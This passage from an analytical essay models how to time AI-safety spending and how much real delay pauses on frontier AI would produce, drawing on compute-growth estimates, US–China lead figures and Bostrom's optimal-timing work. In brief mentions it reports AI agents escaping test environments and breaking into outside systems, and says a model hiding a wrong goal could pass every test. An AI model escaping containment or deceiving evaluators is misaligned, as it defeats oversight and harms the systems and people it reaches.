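A simpler calculation shows why a near deadline favours early spending. If money earns 8.5% a year, $100 becomes $108.50 after a year, but it is worth nothing to the funder if dangerous AI arrives first. Ignoring other factors, waiting is better only if the chance of arrival that year is below 7.8%, and many people at the frontier labs would now put it higher.

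Money in reserve is worth more if the funder gets a warning. In one variant of the model, the funder learns six months ahead that advanced AI is coming and spends 10% of its remaining capital before it arrives. This raises the value of the best schedule by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the capital spent, the gain is 56%.

The model's percentages are much less reliable than its general direction. When the modellers allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. Their estimate of the community's capital also included a share of Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month later. One reviewer found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable, including a result that changed with the units of money. (The modellers replied that this one didn't affect their main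 results, which assumed no spending after a warning.)

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research funded by others. If academics and labs do most of the research, the philanthropist's timing matters much less. With several independent funders, each one's best spending schedule also depends on when the others spend.

### What would have happened without the grant

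A grant can have much less effect if another funder would have paid for the same work. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that nobody else was likely to fund the best work on resilient foods, whereas the billions already committed to AI safety would cover the best projects in that field anyway. But when another funder would have paid, the grant frees that funder's money for something else.

Suppose a project removes 0.2 points of risk per $1 billion, and there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for it. If that funder's next-best project removes 0.05 points per $1 billion, the grant's effect is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.11 points per $1 billion. If the other funder would spend the money outside AI safety, the effect is 0.08 points. Waiting for others can leave a project unfunded, since two funders who both like it may each hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

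When a project needs several funders, adding up their individual effects counts the same result more than once. If two funders are each essential to a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 points, each can correctly claim that the risk would have been 0.01 points higher without them. NunoSempere suggests reducing estimates in proportion to the number of people a result needs, as a rough version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Open Philanthropy sometimes counts all the costs instead. For a trial of a tuberculosis drug, it divided the benefit by the roughly $7 million needed to finish testing the drug and introduce it, although the trial cost $320,000. Using the smaller figure would have made the grant look more than twenty times as cost-effective.

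Workers can replace one another too. When a grantee hires a safety researcher away from a lab, the lab may hire a replacement, so the field can still grow by one. In the bottom-up model above, one hire eventually adds between 0.75 and 5 researchers. The low estimate is below one because the hire keeps others out of the field. An analyst could ask unsuccessful applicants what they did instead. If most found other safety jobs, the shortage is probably of good applicants, and funding more positions will add little.

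Some safety work speeds up AI development, which can make its net effect negative. NunoSempere points out that people from the rationalist community, which was worried about AI early on, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted imitators. Even a small acceleration can outweigh the benefit of a typical grant. In the running example, a year of delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and the $10 million grant above lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. The grant's benefit would be canceled if it brought dangerous AI forward by about 18 hours.

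Safety research reduces more risk per dollar if every lab can use the results. If three labs are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, a technique that only one of them uses can remove at most a third of the risk, and publishing it could triple that reduction. This is an argument for funding open research over work that one lab keeps to itself. But if the technique also makes models more capable, publishing it speeds up all three labs.

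## How much real delay a pause produces

In the running example, a year of effective delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But a twelve-month pause usually delays dangerous AI by less than twelve months. Some research carries on during the pause, developers elsewhere may not join it, and those who do join may catch up quickly once it ends.

### Progress that continues during the pause

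Many proposals would limit only the computing power (compute) that labs use to train models. Models also improve because researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Suppose training compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*. Labs then make a combined gain of *g × a* in a normal year, but only *a* in a year when training compute stays the same. If growth resumes at its old rate after the freeze, they remain behind by:

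*delay = length of freeze × ln g / (ln g + ln a)*

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated *a* in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models on a single capability scale. They measured how much extra compute increases capability among models that share a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year.

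The research group Epoch AI thinks labs may be able to increase training compute fivefold a year (*g*) for another one or two years, before the time it takes to obtain more capacity slows them down. At that rate, a twelve-month freeze produces 5.7 months of delay. Assuming fourfold growth instead, to allow for some slowing, reduces the delay to 5.2 months.

The estimated delay is similar when measured on the capability scale. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by about 0.3 units without any growth in training compute. A one-year freeze in training compute would therefore reduce progress by about 0.25 units, or about 5.5 months at the normal rate.

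The sixfold figure is uncertain because it is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, whose estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. With fourfold compute growth, the delay could be anywhere from three months to the full twelve. The rate also changes over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the efficiency of training an image classifier doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, the same freeze would produce nearly nine months of delay.

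Algorithms probably matter more now. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them.

Progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict code they have not seen. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though the loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic develops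 its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the rate of algorithmic progress has doubled, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, a twelve-month freeze on training compute produces only 3.3 months of delay.

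Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a freeze that covers experiments also slows the algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model an extreme case in which algorithmic progress depends only on experiments:

*yearly gain in efficiency ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

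Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that labs spend on experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, halving the growth rate of all research compute halves the growth rate of capabilities.

Suppose labs hold training and experiment compute constant for a year, and doubling the experiments doubles the yearly algorithmic gain (λ = 1). If compute was growing fourfold a year and algorithms were improving sixfold a year before the freeze, the labs end it 7.8 months behind where they would otherwise have been. The gap then widens towards twelve months, because experiment compute stays a year behind its old path and algorithms gradually fall almost as far behind.

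A lasting slowdown causes a delay that keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. These dates come from a 2025 trend and may already be wrong, but the same slowdown will always delay distant capabilities more than near ones.

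In this model, a shortage of researchers never holds back progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which labour, both human and AI, matters as well:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If a lab cuts its research compute to a quarter and its labour doesn't change, software progress falls to 54% of its former rate. It would fall further if the cut also left fewer chips to run AI researchers.

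Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cut of about this size. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, and they would cap that share at 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

A freeze may also stop some of the algorithmic progress that analysts expect to continue, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves little compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson expects this effect to distort companies' own figures for algorithmic progress only slightly, since they probably measure it every few months.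 The effect could distort the sixfold estimate more, because that estimate compares models released over several years. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect.

A limit on pretraining alone could produce far less delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree not to push pretraining loss below common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. But after pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 was much more capable, largely because of reinforcement learning. The two models are 0.74 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

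Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a pretraining limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to look for better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for labs to build a superhuman AI researcher from them. If so, a pretraining limit might delay that system very little.

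At the other extreme, a government could stop nearly all progress inside the labs it controls. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers.

### Developers who do not stop

When the leader stops alone, dangerous AI arrives at the latest when the next developer builds it. If followers keep to their usual pace:

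*effective delay = the leader's own delay or its lead time, whichever is shorter*

US labs have short leads over one another. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, the first is about 4.4 months ahead of the tenth. This is consistent with Amodei's more recent judgment that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An analyst who converts scores into months should use a recent rate of progress, because Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A given gap in scores now represents about half as many months.

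The estimates for China vary more. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the US lead at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts it at four months for models that anyone can download. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lead could grow to nine months because of US export controls and a crackdown on copying.

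China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the gap as about 3% of performance. Converting that to months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and when models are close to a test's maximum score, even a lead of many months looks like a small difference in scores.

The lead also depends on the capability. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a US and British government test of cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. An analyst mainly worried about cyberattacks should probably assume a longer lead than general benchmarks suggest. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any stronger models that labs keep private.

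The table shows the effective delay from a twelve-month pause if the leading lab's nearest US rival is three months behind, Chinese labs are six months behind, and nobody else is within a year. It uses the 5.2-month delay from the first calculation for a freeze on training compute.

| Who pauses | Freezing training compute only | Stopping all capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab | 3 months | 3 months |
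| All US labs | 5 months | 6 months |
| All US and Chinese labs | 5 months | 12 months |

A stricter pause adds seven months of delay if the US and China stop together, but none if one lab stops alone. Under these assumptions, getting China to join a freeze on training compute adds no delay, because algorithmic progress already limits the delay to about five months.

A lab's pause also has no effect on the arrival date if another lab would have got there first. Anthropic's six-week postponement resembles a freeze on training compute, because smaller-scale research continues. By the first formula, the six weeks delay Anthropic by about 2.6 weeks. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the expected worldwide delay is only about six days. An analyst should raise this estimate to account for the chance that other labs follow Anthropic's example, and lower it if the postponement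 makes them less careful.

Followers may also slow down because they have been copying the leader. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that companies can recover a significant percentage of an expensive training process this way at effectively no cost. Lifland and colleagues expect a US slowdown to slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

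Suppose the follower is L months behind, the leader would need another *m* months to reach the dangerous capability, and copying supplies a share *d* of the follower's pace. The follower can still copy what the leader has already built, so it reaches the leader's present level in L months. After that it has to continue alone at (1 − d) of its usual pace. If the leader stays stopped, the delay is:

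*L + m × d / (1 − d)*

If the US halts with a six-month lead and a dangerous capability twelve months away, a follower that copies nothing reaches that capability six months later than the US would have. The delay is ten months if copying supplies a quarter of the follower's pace, and twelve months if it supplies a third. In that last case, a twelve-month halt in the US alone would delay the capability by a full year. If the capability is only three months away, that delay falls to 7.5 months, because the follower has less ground to cover without a leader to copy.

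Nobody has measured *d*. *America First* suggests that US pacing alone might slow the whole world, but calls this speculation. It asks for a measurement of how much of each non-US release depends on the public capabilities of US models. It also notes that US labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered, so Chinese progress would not stop if the US stopped.

Differences in compute allow a rough guess at how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from copying American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Without copying, Chinese labs would then progress at 53% of the American pace. If they have been keeping up, copying may account for as much as 47% of their progress. This is probably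 an overestimate, because Chinese labs may also get more research out of each chip than American labs do.

Theft could shorten the delay. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the US lead overnight by stealing algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Asia Society points out that the US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Soviet espionage helped to end it. If Chinese labs steal the leader's current model on the first day of a US pause, L falls to zero, and the only remaining delay comes from their slower progress on their own. Some of the pause may therefore have to go towards better security to protect the lead.

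A joint pause by the US and China removes the nearest followers but gives both countries a reason to cheat. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how labs use their compute, partly so that companies can't hide some of it. Under Tadepalli's formula, a secret project with a tenth of the usual research compute and all of the usual labour would make software progress at 35% of the normal rate. Over a twelve-month pause, it would make about four months of progress, cutting the effective delay to about eight months. A real project would probably be slower, because hiding that many researchers is difficult and its training runs would be smaller.

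### Catching up after the pause

These calculations assume that progress returns to its normal pace when the pause ends. Progress may be faster for a while, because chips and ideas accumulated during the pause. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. A limit on pretraining leaves labs with unused algorithms, and a limit on research compute leaves them with chips they can switch back to research.

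Suppose the supply of chips keeps growing fourfold a year during a twelve-month freeze on training compute. When the freeze ends, labs can immediately start training runs four times as large. The table compares this case, in which labs are assumed to return to their original path within three months, with one in which training compute resumes growing at its old rate.

| When the capability would have arrived without the freeze | Delay without catch-up | Delay with catch-up |
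|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Month 6 | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Month 9 | 5.2 months | 3.8 months |
| Month 12 | 5.2 months | 1.9 months |
| Month 18 | 5.2 months | None |

Catch-up doesn't affect capabilities that arrive during the freeze, but it eliminates the delay for those that would have arrived in month 15 or later. A freeze that begins too early may therefore not delay the dangerous capability at all. To account for this, the analyst needs to average the delay over a probability distribution for when that capability would arrive.

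During those three months of catch-up, capabilities improve 2.7 times as fast as normal, which leaves less time to study each new level. For this reason, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause does not maximise the time available at the most critical levels. It recommends instead a tax on deploying highly capable models and limits on research compute that can be adjusted as the danger changes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also favours adjusting the speed of development, and calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position.

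Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, but still support limits on pretraining. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments could also keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. If they let training compute grow by no more than fourfold a year from its frozen level, labs can't use their stockpile of chips all at once, and the 5.2-month delay remains.

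The amount of catch-up after a pause depends on what continues during it. If labs keep serving customers, they keep earning money and have a reason to keep buying chips. Epoch AI's projection assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain it, so many of the chips that arrive during a one-year pause will probably come from earlier orders. A longer pause might discourage investors, and a shortage of chips could then prolong the delay after the pause ends. Fewer research ideas will accumulate if the pause covers experiments as well as training. Some of the ideas that do accumulate will work less well than expected, because nobody has tried them in a large training run.

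Historical evidence from other technologies is thin. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. This looks like catch-up, but the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis also gave both sides reasons to test more, and the number of tests is a poor measure of how good the weapons were.

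The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a closer comparison, although no pause came before it. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% around the time labs turned to reinforcement learning to build these models. Applying one method to models and chips that largely existed already may therefore have produced a lot of progress quickly. If labs discovered several such methods during a pause but could not use them until it ended, progress could catch up quickly.

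A planned pause may also replace stoppages that would have happened anyway. Parrack reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks that the US would lose little or no speed. That would reassure a government worried about China, but it would also mean that the pause produces less real delay. If a three-month pause prevents an accident that would have forced a two-month stop, it adds only one month of delay.

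## Modelling how risk falls during a delay

A delay lowers the risk only as far as people use the time to make AI safer. The simplest model assumes that each year of work removes the same fraction of the risk that remains:

*P(t) = P₀ × (1 − r)^t*

P₀ is the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI is launched today, r is the safety progress rate and t is the effective delay in years. Nobody has measured r, so all the rates that follow are assumptions. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each year of delay removes if P₀ is 20%.

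| Year of delay | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Third | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tenth | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Risk left after ten years | 18.1% | 7.0% | 0.02% |

Each further year of delay removes less risk than the one before, and the gains shrink fastest when progress is fast. From the fourth year on, each year removes more risk at a rate of 10% than at 50%, because at 50% so little risk is left by then.

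As with the returns curves, an analyst who can't choose between the three rates should average the results. With equal weight on each rate, a five-year delay removes 9.5 points on average. Putting the average rate of about 20% into the formula instead gives 13.6 points, which is too high.

The rate may also change over time. In the running example, the first year of delay cuts an 8% risk by half a percentage point, or about 6% of it. The second year removes 0.38 points and the third 0.31, so by the third year the proportional rate has fallen to about 4%. The example also has a floor of two percentage points, whereas the constant-rate formula eventually reduces the risk to almost zero. An analyst who expects a floor should apply r only to the part of the risk above it.

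*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) proposes that risk falls in a straight line instead. Its guesses are that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, but the essay predicts that growing numbers of researchers and a better idea of which AI designs matter will compensate. The fortieth year of delay therefore reduces risk by as many points as the first, so the proportional reduction rises from 2% a year at the start to 10% a year once only ten points remain.

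### When waiting stops being worthwhile

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses the constant-rate formula to find the launch date for superintelligence that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. In the basic model, these people have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the launch succeeds, new medicine permanently gives them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises their life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. This valuation is person-affecting, meaning it gives no weight to people who don't exist yet.

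Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than about 2.5 points multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed. Bostrom's equations imply an exact threshold:

*launch once the risk is below (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)*

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is −ln(1 − r), the continuous version of the safety progress rate. The table gives this threshold and some of Bostrom's optimal waits.

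| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour short waits. At 1% a year, a delay reduces risk so little that the deaths during it outweigh the benefit unless the starting risk is above 69%. At 99% a year, it is worth waiting until risk falls to 0.5%, but that happens within about a year. Waits are longest at rates in between, where each year reduces risk enough to justify the delay but reaching an acceptable level takes many years. From a starting risk of 20%, the longest wait the formula gives is about 3.3 years, at a rate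 of about 25% a year.

The threshold is the same whatever the starting risk. At 10% progress a year, it is best to launch once risk has fallen to 19%, so the best delay removes 31 percentage points of risk if the starting risk is 50% and 61 if it is 80%. A forecaster with a higher baseline risk should therefore expect a well-timed pause to achieve more, even if they are no more optimistic about the rate of safety research.

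Extending the assumed 1,400-year lifespan makes little difference. Making it infinite raises the threshold at 10% progress only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the threshold would drop to 6.4%, and the best wait when starting at 20% would grow from eight months to almost eleven years.

### Early and late pauses

If risk falls at a constant rate, each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Bostrom doubts that the rate is constant and divides the time into phases. Until the dangerous system exists, researchers have to work on weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists but before its general release, they can study it directly under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

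In the scenarios, the system arrives after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until then. The table shows the rates after it arrives and how they affect a 20% risk.

| Time after the system exists | Assumed progress per year | Risk at the end | Points removed, as a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 20 |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 3.5 |
| Next five years | 5% (10% in half the scenarios) | 8.1% | 0.5 |
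| Afterwards | 2% | Falls slowly | 0.2 at first |

The first 3.6 months remove more risk than the following six years put together.

This makes a late pause much more valuable than an early one. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year for five years, reaching 15.5% when the system arrives. Delaying its arrival by a year would lower the risk by a further 0.8 points, while holding back the finished system for a year would lower it by 6.7 points. Even a lab with a three-month lead could remove about 4 points before its nearest rival caught up. Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early follows the same logic.

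The advantage applies only to the first part of a late pause. If the lab was going to hold the system back for 1.3 years anyway, the burst is over by then, and another year at the end removes 5% of the remaining risk, the same as one at the beginning. An analyst comparing the two therefore has to know how long developers would wait without the policy. The comparison also assumes that somebody can recognise the dangerous system when it arrives and hold it back. If developers release each model gradually and use it to build the next, there may be no clear moment to stop.

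Bostrom also calculates the best length for the late pause, using versions of his model that discount the future by 3% a year, assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. If the system already exists and progress later settles at 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. If the system arrives after five years of progress at 5% a year, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% is 9.4 months.

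These waits are less informative than they look, because they mostly reflect when Bostrom assumes that research becomes less productive. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks, a pause is recommended in 44 combinations. In 32 of them, it ends after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. If the burst of rapid progress lasted a year, many of the recommended pauses would be longer.

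The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase too, the best plan in the five-year scenario, with risk again starting at 20%, is to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years. By the rates above, the launch risk is then 10.5%, compared with 9.4% under the best plan when the five years can't be skipped. Skipping them therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point. It is still the better plan in the model because a successful launch saves people about four and a half years earlier.

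### Letting tests decide

A fixed date can't be adjusted to what researchers learn while they wait. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk as before. Researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its value, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk.

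The first test comes after a little over two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the estimate drops to 24%. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. The system has a 60% chance of passing, so the two outcomes still average 40%. The test itself lowers the risk only if decision-makers would launch a system that passed and hold back one that failed.

The best plan is therefore a policy, a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results. Bostrom calculated it by starting from the last possible decision and working backwards. In the scenario with five years of 10% progress before the system exists, the expected pause is 4.7 months if the system starts with a 1% risk, 3.1 years if it starts at 50%, and 5.6 years if it starts at 99%.

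Compared with the best fixed pause, testing in that scenario lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. But testing can raise the risk. If the system exists at the outset and progress later settles at 10% a year, the best policy with testing is to launch after 4.2 years on average instead of 6.3, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. This is still an improvement in Bostrom's model, because people whose systems pass get the benefits sooner. An analyst who only wants to estimate the effect on risk therefore can't assume that testing lowers it.

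The tests in the model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests might be worse, since an AI that concealed a wrong goal could pass every time.

### Other ways of valuing the wait

Bostrom's waits are short largely because, in his model, 2.5% of the population dies in each year of delay. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, counts only threats to humanity as a whole. In Binder's model, safety is the chance that the launch goes well, and the best policy is to wait until its proportional rate of improvement falls to the background hazard, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first.

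Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That roughly equals the ordinary death rate, which is why the best delay in Bostrom's model is only eight months. But if the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the gain is 25 times the hazard. Under Binder's rule, launching is then best once the risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years.

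Much therefore depends on the background hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's estimates, which put the total natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. A year's delay adds almost no risk from these sources. According to the essay, a stronger reason to hurry is that future technologies such as synthetic biology could be very dangerous without an aligned superintelligence to defend against them. An analyst who expects those dangers to grow should use a hazard that rises over time, and would wait less than 29 years.

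In other economists' models, the danger lasts as long as AI is in use. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a post named after the paper, extends this model to include economic growth without AI and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer.

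Houlden first models a six-month pause before society uses an AI that raises growth to 30% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The pause cuts the annual risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. If society then ran the AI for ten years, a cut to 0.9% would lower the total risk from 9.6% to 8.6%. In Houlden's model, however, society runs a safer AI for longer, which offsets some of the reduction in total risk.

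The pause made society better off only if people still valued extra consumption highly once they were rich and either discounted the future at a low rate or got the larger cut in risk. The biggest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future, and some other cases showed losses of around 0.4%. Houlden then let society choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by about 10% for each year of waiting. The best length was zero in some versions and 5 or 13 years in others, with the longer pauses lowering the annual risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for these results and found that some of the cases with no pause should have had one.

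### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's valuation rather than his risk formulas. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Habryka, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the choice of ethics determines the answer in advance. If only living people matter and only AI can give them very long lives, huge risks will naturally be acceptable under the model. Habryka adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

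Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Habryka answered that much of the paper is nevertheless worded as if it did.

Jan Kulveit objected that even living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. Accounting for the wish that the world not end would require a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which Bostrom left for future work.

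Another commenter measured how much this omission matters. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, Bostrom's best wait of eight months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years. By the constant-rate formula, the launch risk would then be 6.3% instead of 18.6%. The optimum is therefore quite flat, and a modest concern for the future is enough to turn the advice from a short pause into a long one. (The same commenter found a misprint in Bostrom's table. With a 95% starting risk and 1% progress a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

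Several people asked why the main model rules out long lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research might defeat ageing within a few decades, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom tests a version in which death rates collapse as soon as the system exists. With the system available at the outset and safety progress later settling at 5% a year, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80%. He does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. In the discussion, Bostrom accepted that longevity medicine would justify longer waits, but noted that progress has been slow so far. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, this would be another reason to pause late.

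At a constant rate of progress, the launch is not postponed forever in the model. The threshold stays at 18.6% while the risk keeps falling, so people who repeat the calculation a year later have a year less to wait. One reader had feared that the launch would never happen because each new generation would postpone it for its own sake. Bostrom worries instead that postponement could be endless because people in power may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

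An analyst can use the risk side of Bostrom's models without accepting the valuation. Given the same rates, a late year of delay removes 6.7 percentage points of risk and an early one removes 0.8, regardless of whose lives are counted. The best wait also remains short at extreme rates of safety progress. With Binder's rule, a 0.1% hazard and a 20% starting risk, it is zero if safety progress is below about 0.4% a year, almost 80 years if progress is around 1%, and a year and a half if it is 99%. The advice to hurry towards the system and the level of risk at which to launch do depend on the valuation.

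## Evidence on whether extra time makes AI safer

The rates of safety progress in Bostrom's models are assumptions, as they are in every model of a pause. People who have debated this for years still disagree about whether extra time would make AI much safer or hardly change the risk of catastrophe.

In an online debate about the ethics of delay, one supporter guessed that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk of catastrophe, because researchers would do far more safety work before dangerous systems arrived. Amodei hopes that even an extra year or two would help a lot. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed.

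The other debater doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount. The usual argument for this view is that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it, so a pause stops much of the safety work too.

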